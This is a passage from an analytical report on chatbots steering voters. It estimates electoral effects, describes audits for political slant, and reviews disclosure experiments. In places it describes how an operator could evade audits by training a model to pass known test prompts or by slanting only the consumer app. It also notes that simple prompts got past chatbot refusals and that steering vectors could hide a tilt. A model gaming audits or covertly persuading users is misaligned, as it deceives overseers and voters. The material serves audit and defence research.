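Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote, so their results can be used to check the 4% switching rate. For each candidate, the table starts with the difference in support between people whose chatbot argued for that candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. The sum of the two differences is the difference in the candidates' margin between the groups. If the chatbots were equally persuasive, each accounts for half of that sum. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so dividing the sum by four gives the equivalent switching rate.

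| Election | Gaps in support (points) | Equivalent switching rate | Margin shift, 8% exposed (points) | Margin shift, 40% exposed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | 4.6% | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | 3.9% | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Poland, 2025, runoff | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 | 6.2% | 0.33 | 1.64 |

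A 4% rate is realistic for Canada and Poland but about three times too high for an American presidential election. These rates are also based on intentions stated after conversations in which the chatbot argued openly for one candidate.

The estimate that a third of the effect lasts comes from the American follow-up a month later, which measured ratings of the candidates, so applying it to votes is a guess. If every switch lasted, the margin in the original example would move by 0.64 points.

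The formula also leaves out turnout. Suppose half of the exposed voters already support the favoured candidate, the chatbot raises their chance of voting by 2.5 percentage points, and a third of that increase lasts. The margin would grow by only another 0.03 points.

### Reasons to expect less

Many people don't want a chatbot's help with their vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 56% said they never use chatbots for information about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms.

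Vargiu and Nai point out that, outside experiments, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI. Those who do may be harder to persuade than paid participants. The framework's researchers saw a sign of this in the transcripts, where people recruited through Prolific engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people who came from Meta adverts. Self-selection could also have the opposite effect, since someone who asks a chatbot how to choose between two candidates is presumably undecided and may be easier to persuade than the average participant.

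Competing chatbots limit how much any one operator can shift an election. If one steered chatbot reaches 5% of voters and another, steering the opposite way, reaches 3%, the net exposure is 2%, and the margin moves by about 0.05 points with the other inputs unchanged. But most operators have no reason to steer in the opposite direction, and a balanced competitor limits the steered chatbot's reach but doesn't reverse its effect on the people who use it.

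Existing loyalties are the strongest reason to doubt that chatbots' effects on opinion would change the result of a presidential race. In the American experiment, a statistical model based almost entirely on people's earlier ratings of Harris and Trump accounted for 94% of the variation in their later ratings. The figure was about 79% in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots also had larger effects.

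### Reasons to expect more

Some elections are close enough for very small shifts to matter. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Even the smallest shift in the table, 0.07 points, would be about 4,200 votes there. Nawrocki won the 2025 Polish runoff by a wider margin of about 1.8 points, slightly more than the table's estimate for a steered chatbot that 40% of voters consult.

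Almost anything a campaign does could decide a race as close as Florida's. But campaigns have to guess which races will be close and spend their money there, while the operator of a widely used chatbot could slant its answers about every race at little extra cost.

Chatbots can probably sway voters more in obscure contests than in famous ones, because voters know less about them and hear from fewer rival sources. In the Massachusetts experiment on a psychedelic drugs ballot measure, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a Yes or a No vote to people without extreme views on the measure. Afterwards the two groups were 23 points apart on a 0 to 100 scale. The gap was only 3 points between people whose chatbots argued for Harris and those whose chatbots argued for Trump, although that experiment included people with extreme views.

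If 8% of the 10,000 voters in a school board election consult the chatbot, 10% of those switch candidates and half of the switches last, the chatbot changes 40 votes and moves the margin by 80, or 0.8 points. The 10% is a guess, since an experiment on a ballot measure can't show how many people would switch between candidates. The 8% might also be too high, because fewer people may think to ask about the school board.

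Repeated contact could raise both switching and persistence. The framework's researchers expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users trust them more and form parasocial relationships with them, but they tested only single conversations. They add that keeping people talking for months would be expensive, which is true for a campaign that has to recruit its audience but not for a company whose customers already use its assistant every day. Such a company could also slant its answers about wages or immigration long before an election, and reach people who would tell a pollster they had never asked a chatbot about voting.

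A single operator could do this to all its users at once, pushing every close race in the same direction. The result might be a few extra seats in a legislature, with no single race looking unusual. A shift of 0.2 points is far smaller than the normal error in opinion polls, so neither polls nor election returns would reveal it.

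## Detecting a political slant in a chatbot

If polls and election returns would not reveal a steered chatbot, investigators have to start with its answers. In an *audit*, someone systematically tests a chatbot and records and scores its answers. Suppose an auditor suspects the assistant that mentions job losses first whenever the minimum wage comes up. Asking it 500 questions about wages could show that its answers lean towards No, but not that anyone intended the slant or that it changed any voter's mind.

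### Making a model choose a candidate

A direct way to test a chatbot for political slant is to make it pick a side. On 21 October 2026, the research team Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the team's published data, describes the method. The team gave the models each race but not the candidates, and told them to name one person rather than hedge or list both sides without deciding. Both models could search the web. The team asked every question three times, for 1,437 answers per model.

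| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

The figures that made headlines, about 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, include only the answers that chose one of the two main parties. Among all answers, 75% of GPT's were Democratic and 66% of Grok's were Republican, which is still a heavy lean in opposite directions.

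A forced choice shows which candidate a model prefers, but not how strongly. A model that rated every Democrat at 51 and every Republican at 49 would choose the Democrat in all 479 races, and would look as partisan as one that rated them at 90 and 10. One general preference for a party would also determine the choice in nearly all the races, so they are not 479 separate pieces of evidence.

Convovo sent its questions through each company's *API* (application programming interface), which lets software query a model without the consumer app. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT aims to be objective by default in political conversations and that the test does not reflect what its users normally experience. That is a fair reason not to treat the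 97% as a fact about ChatGPT. But Parikh says simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations. Other companies also build chatbots on these APIs, and those chatbots may answer questions that the apps refuse.

In a test of 30 races with web search turned off, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and refused to choose five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

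The evidence for GPT is good because its preference persisted without web pages to influence it. For Grok, the test mainly shows that it rarely answers without search, so nobody can tell which party it would have preferred. In a larger test without search, the researchers supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. As 林 points out, this version changed two things at once.

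The sources Grok used could well explain its choices. It cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found in *MillStone* that an authoritative source can easily sway a model's stance on most issues.

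However, the models also chose their own search terms. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime. A model that already leaned one way might therefore find pages that supported its leaning. An auditor could test this by giving each model the pages that the other had found and checking whether its choice changed. Sources may also vary with the wording of the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traces what five models read about the 2026 Senate races and reports that Grok often read the New York Times.

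### Tests of balance

Most people who ask about politics want an explanation, so other tests score how balanced an answer is. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Anthropic's *paired prompts* method gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, for example to defend the Republican and then the Democratic health care policy. The company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair counts as even-handed if the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

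The table sets these scores beside the Post's results, which come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.8, 43% |
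| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 80% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | Not tested |
| Gab | Not tested | Arya, 50% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | V4 Pro, 70% |

The four companies in both tests rank in the same order, but Claude looks almost perfectly balanced in one test and one-sided nearly half the time in the other. The newer model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95% in April 2026.

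The more likely reason is that the tests measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue only against it when asked whether it is right. The Post's test would catch this, but paired prompts might not. An operator who wanted to defeat a minimum-wage measure could therefore slant only the replies to neutral questions and still do well on Anthropic's test.

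The Post's test probably makes chatbots look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, from the news summary site AInauten, reports that the newspaper limited answers to 30 words. That is barely enough for one argument on each side, so a model that normally gives both may have kept only the one it favoured. Like Convovo, the Post accessed the models through APIs, with no personalisation.

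### What counts as neutral

The Post's test treats an answer as balanced if it argues for both sides. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Readers would disagree about whether that shows balance or a failure of judgement. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that presenting them as equals would distort the facts.

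Public opinion could serve as the standard instead. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. But a chatbot that followed majorities would have to change its answers whenever the polls did. A third possibility is to ask users. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that when Hall and his coauthors did this, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. If people from both parties see the same lean, the finding does not depend on one researcher's politics. However, users often miss a slant, as many did in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

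Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines. An auditor looking for steering can avoid part of this problem by comparing a chatbot with itself. If its answers on wages moved to the right on 12 October, or move back when someone deletes a line from the system prompt, the auditor can detect the change without knowing what a neutral answer would be.

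OpenAI's definition is broader than Anthropic's and covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its models did well on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal wording had the largest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors.

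The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If 3.9% of responses were political, the share that Zu found for conversations, up to one in 390 political responses could have been biased. The test also left out web search, which Grok's recommendations seemed to depend on. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still cites this evaluation and gives no newer scores.

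Both companies use language models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of replies was even-handed 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign of consistency, but the two models might both accept the same slant as normal, since *IssueBench* found that different companies' models share many biases. GPT-5 also sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Auditors could check a grader by mixing in answers they had slanted by a known amount.

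The rankings also call for some caution because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it says system prompts can noticeably change the scores. It also scored only single replies, and some slants may emerge over a longer conversation.

### Audits in users' own accounts

A test through an API shows how a model responds when it has no stored information about the user. It misses the effect of ChatGPT's memory, which works even if users never ask it to remember anything. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) note that users may be unaware of this kind of personalisation.

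Auditors can test a chatbot for political slant with invented users, which lets them change one detail about a user and keep everything else the same. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play people with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The study of party recommendations in Japan used 36,300 synthetic voter profiles, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. But a profile that states a party and a region gives a chatbot very different material from someone who has spent two years asking about lorry repairs and a daughter's asthma.

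The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton sent chatbots questions from the real accounts of its 160 participants, using a browser extension they had installed. The questions covered Senate candidates, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Participants could read every answer and hide personal details before sharing it.

Asking each question twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Memory then accounts for the extra 0.1. The actual effect was about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations (SD). Part of the change went in no consistent political direction, but on average answers moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party.

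The largest differences were in answers about news. Sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The only two outright recommendations came with memory on. But memory did not always make answers more partisan. A Republican who asked about Ohio's Senate race got an answer rated −1.5 (on the Democratic side) without memory and one rated 0 with it.

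This is good evidence that ChatGPT personalises political answers slightly. The memory-off answers are an imperfect baseline, because a model may still see the user's name, rough location and patterns of use. The questions were also written by the researchers, and participants' own wording might bring out more or less of the slant. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary.

A slant towards each user's own party does not look like engineered steering. But comparing answers with and without memory is a poor way to find a slant that every user gets. If an operator put the same instruction in everyone's system prompt, it would affect both sets of answers, and its effect would largely cancel out in the comparison.

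### How many answers an audit needs

Small slants are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between answers. An auditor who compares pairs of answers can record the difference in slant within each pair and average the differences. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number of independent pairs needed is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 7.85 ÷ *d*²

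Here *d* is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Detecting a *d* of 0.12 takes about 545 pairs, and detecting a *d* of 0.10 takes about 785.

Published studies often report effects in SDs of individual answers, not SDs of the differences between paired answers. The two SDs are equal if the paired answers have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, detecting a shift of 0.10 SD in individual answers takes only about 314 pairs, because the answers within a pair differ less by chance. This is a reason to ask the same question in the same account, as the Princeton researchers did.

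Answers from one account also tend to resemble each other, so an auditor learns less from ten pairs from one user than from one pair from each of ten users. The required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pairs per user and *r* is the correlation between the differences from the same user. With five pairs per user and an *r* of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the auditor needs about 1,413 pairs from 283 users.

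The 576 answers to requests for voting advice amount to about 144 questions asked four times each. Treated as 144 independent pairs, they are enough to reliably detect only a shift of 0.23 or more. The Princeton researchers could detect smaller effects because they combined several kinds of question, but they can therefore say less about any one kind.

### Slants that reach only some users

A slant that affects few users is hard to detect from an average. Suppose an operator shifts answers by 0.5 SD for 5% of users, perhaps undecided voters in close districts. The average shift across all users is 0.025 SD, and an auditor who samples users at random would need about 12,560 pairs to detect it, compared with about 32 if the auditor knew which users to test. If the slant reached just 1% of users, a random sample of 160 users would have a 20% chance of including none of them.

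A test can just as easily miss a slant because of when it is run. Convovo's main test took place on 21 October, so it could not have caught an instruction added on the last weekend of the campaign. The Princeton audit covered that weekend but cannot show what the same users were reading in September. Tests can also miss a slant on topics they leave out. A list of 150 national topics will not include a county's vote on a new reservoir, although a chatbot might have the most influence in obscure contests.

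An operator can prepare for a test it knows about. Anthropic published its test prompts and grading instructions so that others could check and repeat its work. But an operator that wanted to hide a slant could train its model to do well on those prompts, or apply the slant in the consumer app but not in the API. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

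Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, using ordinary accounts and repeating the test often. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for systems that repeatedly question many models on a wide range of subjects and record the answers, though it acknowledges that this is expensive. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes an earlier project in which researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, collecting over 16 million responses. In 2026 MIT researchers ran a public dashboard, the LLM Election Observatory, that tracked chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026).

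A long record can show that answers on one subject changed overnight, and roughly when. But it misses a slant that depends on a user's private history. To detect that, researchers need *data donation*, in which users hand over copies of their conversations. Donors volunteer, so they may not be typical, and they may withhold the conversations that matter most. But thousands of donated conversations could reveal that the chatbot answered questions about the reservoir differently in two neighbourhoods, which nobody would have thought to test.

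### Whether opinions moved

None of these audits measured users' opinions. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* notes that the Washington Post's test covered short answers, not how anyone voted. A slanted answer may not change a reader's mind, while the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment shifted participants from both parties to the left on some subjects.

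Measuring a slant's effect on people requires random assignment and a much larger sample than measuring the slant itself. Suppose a slanted assistant moves opinion by 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a balanced one, and answers have a standard deviation of 25. Detecting this effect would take about 9,800 people in each group. An outside researcher could recruit that many people and randomly assign them to one of two custom-built assistants, but only ChatGPT's operator could randomly assign its existing users to different hidden instructions. If the operator had run such an experiment and recorded users' political views as the outcome, its files would be evidence of both effect and intent.

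### Evidence of intent

Motive is a poor guide to what a chatbot does, though people often infer intent from it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates, according to Begeek's report on Grok's recommendations. Yet in the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. Arya, which Gab markets as a conservative model, produced left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

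An unusual pattern is better evidence of deliberate steering than a general lean is. On transgender rights, Grok departed from its general lean and gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that subject. An instruction could explain the exception, but a model that had learned from Musk's posts might pick up the same position without one. It would be much harder to attribute a slant to training data if it appeared only for undecided voters in close races during the final week.

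Instruction logs could settle many cases. A useful log would contain every version of the system prompt, with its date, who wrote it, who approved it and which users received it. Convovo found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra *tokens* (words or parts of words), or roughly 900 English words, that the team had not written and could not read or remove. The extra tokens might be political instructions or routine directions for searching the web, and xAI's records would show which.

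Even a complete prompt may show what caused a slant but not its purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's slant on abortion to a guideline, but the guideline does not show why it was written. The purpose is more likely to appear in the discussion around a change, such as a request for the new wording before a vote or a test report that tracks support for a party. Investigators can find the relevant messages by using *version histories*, which record each change to a prompt, model or search system. They can match the day answers shifted to the changes made that day, as xAI presumably did when it traced Grok's remarks about South Africa to an unauthorised edit.

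If the slant comes from training, it won't be visible in the prompt. The relevant records are the texts that developers selected, the instructions they gave to the people or models that graded answers, and the scores those graders gave. A rule that gave higher marks to answers critical of wage increases would be strong evidence, especially if the company had publicly promised balance. Anthropic has published some of the traits it trains into Claude, including not trying to influence users' views on divisive subjects. Auditors can compare such published aims with a model's behaviour. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan wants companies to make their value systems clear.

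A chatbot's slant may come from the operator that deployed it rather than the company that developed the model. Anthropic's standard of even-handedness applies to its own platforms, and other companies may configure Claude to reflect their own views within Anthropic's usage policy. If a campaign's contractor used Claude to run a slanted chatbot presented as a "neutral guide", the evidence of intent would be in the contractor's files.

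Researchers with access to a model's weights could also examine its internal workings. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by adding a steering vector to its activations, and an operator might tilt its politics in the same way without changing the prompt. Investigators could look for an added vector in the software that runs the model, or compare the activations of two versions on the same question about wages. This might find an undocumented slant, but it would not reveal who, if anyone, intended it, because a preference the model absorbed from its training text could look much the same as one a developer reinforced on purpose.

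Most of this evidence belongs to the operator, which can refuse to share it. Courts and regulators can sometimes compel disclosure, and employees may come forward. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. This access covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these platforms or search engines. A state that runs its own chatbot, or a group that runs a freely available model on a private server, is unlikely to comply with such a request. Outside researchers would then have only the chatbot's answers and any conversations users donated.

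## Whether disclosure changes how people respond

Besides auditing chatbots, a way to protect users against steering is to tell them more about the chatbot so they can take that into account. A notice could disclose five things. The examples in the table are for an assistant whose operator wants the minimum-wage measure to fail.

| Kind of disclosure | Example of a notice |
|---|---|
| AI identity | "You are talking to an AI." |
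| Operator or sponsor | "The No campaign pays for this assistant." |
| Persuasive intent | "This assistant is trying to change your opinion." |
| Lean | "Its answers favour a No vote." |
| Instructions | "It has orders to mention job losses first when you ask about wages." |

When an operator honestly shows users any of the last three notices, its engineered steering becomes open persuasion. Experiments that compare the same chatbot with and without such a notice therefore also measure how much an operator gains by hiding its purpose.

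### Persuasion knowledge

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model* in 1994, which holds that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them. When they recognise an attempt, they use this knowledge to cope with it, for instance by questioning the speaker's motives or thinking of counterarguments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) separates two parts of this knowledge: recognising that something is advertising, and understanding that its purpose is to change one's mind.

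On this model, a notice works only if it tells people something relevant to motive that they didn't already know. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, and being an AI is not a motive. A sponsor's name reveals a motive only to people who know what the sponsor wants, so "Citizens for Opportunity" is less useful than "the No campaign". A notice of intent states the motive. Users who know which way a chatbot leans also know which claims to discount, and users who know its instructions can ask for what is missing, such as the studies that found no job losses.

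### Labels that identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Almost 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it.

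The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Earlier results were also more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But Eder and colleagues found that such judgements poorly predict actual persuasion, so this result doesn't conflict with Gallegos and colleagues' finding.

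*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a later trial of the label in live conversation. In it, 1,500 British adults talked with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. The control group saw no notice, while a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinions moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

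In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked with an AI. Nearly 30% of the control group reported seeing a label they had not been shown. Participants therefore already knew what the label disclosed, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

An AI label might matter more if people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. Two experiments on correcting false beliefs had conflicting results on this. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they would talk with an AI and others that they would talk with an "expert". The chatbot reduced belief about equally in both groups. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had participants discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. Confidence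 in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking with an AI and by about 13 among those who believed it was a human.

The second result may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people resembled the rest in age, education and prior belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general and so harder to persuade. Still, people rated the supposed human as more neutral, which could explain a real difference in persuasion. AI labels may therefore be useful against undisclosed AI accounts like those on Reddit, even if they do little for chatbot users.

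### How people judge campaigns that use AI

People can object to a campaign's methods without becoming harder to persuade. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* measured such objections among 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in early 2026. Respondents named an issue they cared about and imagined being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them. The researchers varied whether the contact came from a human or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade. The table shows the average effects on seven-point scales.

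| Judgement | Persuasive rather than informational | AI rather than human |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 US, +0.79 UK | +0.19 US, +0.27 UK |
| Acceptability | −0.50 US, −0.57 UK | −0.58 US, −0.55 UK |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 US, +0.56 UK | +0.38 US, +0.50 UK |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 US, +0.40 UK | +0.55 US, +0.48 UK |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 US (not significant), −0.23 UK | No significant effect |

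Persuasive intent made people feel their freedom was under threat, while the use of AI mainly struck them as improper. The negative effect of both together was no greater than the sum of their separate effects, and in the UK it was somewhat smaller than that sum on several measures.

Nobody in this study talked with a chatbot or heard an argument, so it measured disapproval of AI outreach, not resistance to persuasion. Respondents disliked AI outreach but were about as willing to take part in it as in outreach by a human. Their disapproval also depends on having a human alternative in mind. In the live trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where everyone talked with the same AI, labelling it as an AI did not make people feel more manipulated or colder towards it.

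### Sponsorship notices

Most evidence about naming a sponsor comes from marketing. A meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers on sponsorship disclosures in blogs, television programmes, games and other media. Disclosure increased understanding that the content was meant to persuade (correlation 0.26). It also increased resistance (0.11) and made attitudes to the brand less favourable (−0.11), but these effects were smaller. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 SD between two groups of equal size. Disclosure had no significant effect on intentions to buy or to act in other ways that favoured the brand.

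The two parts of persuasion knowledge were linked to different responses. People who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better but liked it no less, while those who understood the persuasive purpose liked it less. These are correlations between responses, so they don't prove which caused which, but they fit the chatbot results. In smaller experiments on sponsored blogs, *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues, 2016) found that participants who recognised the persuasion attempt resisted it with both counterarguments and negative feelings.

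Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, note that disclosing a sponsorship can also make an influencer seem more honest, and that studies disagree about how it affects followers' attitudes. A chatbot that disclosed its funding might benefit similarly if users took this as a sign that nothing else was hidden.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested whether disclosing sponsorship affected people's choices when chatbots recommended e-books. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When chatbots promoted these books without disclosing the sponsorship, 61% of participants picked one. When participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

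Shoppers who saw a label had little reason to resist the sponsored books, because those books were no worse on average than the others and shoppers lost nothing by choosing badly. Voters may react more strongly to learning that a political party is paying for their information. No trial has tested this by giving people the same political chatbot with and without the sponsor's name.

### Disclosing intent, instructions and lean

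The third group in the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the AI label and further details about the chatbot. Participants read on the card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would defend, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it was not to admit its goal. The card also included part of the chatbot's prompt. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups.

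Compared with the control group, these participants silently argued more with the chatbot, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They were no angrier and wrote slightly more messages, so they did not protect themselves by ending the conversation early.

The chatbot's imaginary operator therefore gained between 6 and 7 points from concealment. The operator of a general-purpose assistant might gain more, because everyone in the trial, including the control group, knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy and could have guessed its aim. But the researchers chose issues on which chatbots had previously been unusually persuasive, which left more persuasion for the notice to remove.

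The trial can't show which part of the notice worked, because the card disclosed the intent, the lean and the instructions together. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* separates some of these disclosures. Its two experiments, with 3,208 Americans in total, used a general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. The warning cut persuasion by 46% on average.

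In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way their chatbot would argue. Compared with no warning, the general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Knowing the direction seems to have added little, although a modest benefit could have gone undetected with only about 400 people per group. Anyone, including a school or a newspaper, can issue a general warning without knowing what a particular operator has done, whereas a specific warning depends on the operator disclosing its intent honestly.

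The direction of the disclosed bias mattered more in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In that study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a chatbot instructed to correct it truthfully. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which reduced the correction's effect by 23%. A stronger warning also described possible political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. It reduced the effect by 28%, but the difference is too small to show that information about the operator had any additional effect.

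Both messages worked significantly better than a third, which described a bias that AI companies were trying to fix but didn't state its direction. The general warning in the other experiments didn't state a direction either, but it described deliberate manipulation. People may need to suspect a motive or an opponent before they resist, and a technical flaw gives them no reason to suspect either.

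### When warnings fail

In the experiments on slanted writing suggestions, warnings did not help. According to Scientific American, participants' views still shifted when researchers told them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased.

The form of the slant could explain this. Users can argue with a chatbot that is making a case, and in the chatbot experiments, people who had been warned argued more. An autocomplete suggestion finishes the user's own sentence, so there is no opposing case to answer. An engineered slant in an everyday answer falls somewhere between these. Someone who asks what a ballot measure would do and gets a calm summary that omits one study may find nothing to dispute, even after a warning. The trials in which warnings worked all used chatbots that argued for a position, so they probably overestimate how well warnings work against a subtle slant. In Fisher and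 colleagues' experiment, noticing a slant did not seem to protect people either.

Many notices also go unread. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies of sponsorship notices and found that awareness of the notices was rather low, though they worked when people noticed them. The British chatbot trial avoided this problem by keeping participants on the card for at least ten seconds. If a fifth of users noticed a smaller version, and it had the same effect on them, the average shift would fall only from 12.6 points to about 11.2.

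Noticing a label may not be enough either. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. When they learned afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, even in the group that had already seen the labels. Those participants apparently learned something from the later explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

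### Costs to honest chatbots, and gains to dishonest ones

A warning can also make people less likely to accept an accurate correction. The chatbot that corrected economic misconceptions argued for the consensus among academic economists. Among participants who strongly believed a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. That warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their views again.

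Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about the same chatbot, and persuasion fell in both groups. A warning evidently doesn't have to be accurate to work, so a politician could use one to discredit a balanced assistant whose answers were inconvenient.

The general warning about manipulation had no significant effect on trust in AI. This is encouraging, but the experiments did not test whether people who read the warning learned less from a balanced chatbot.

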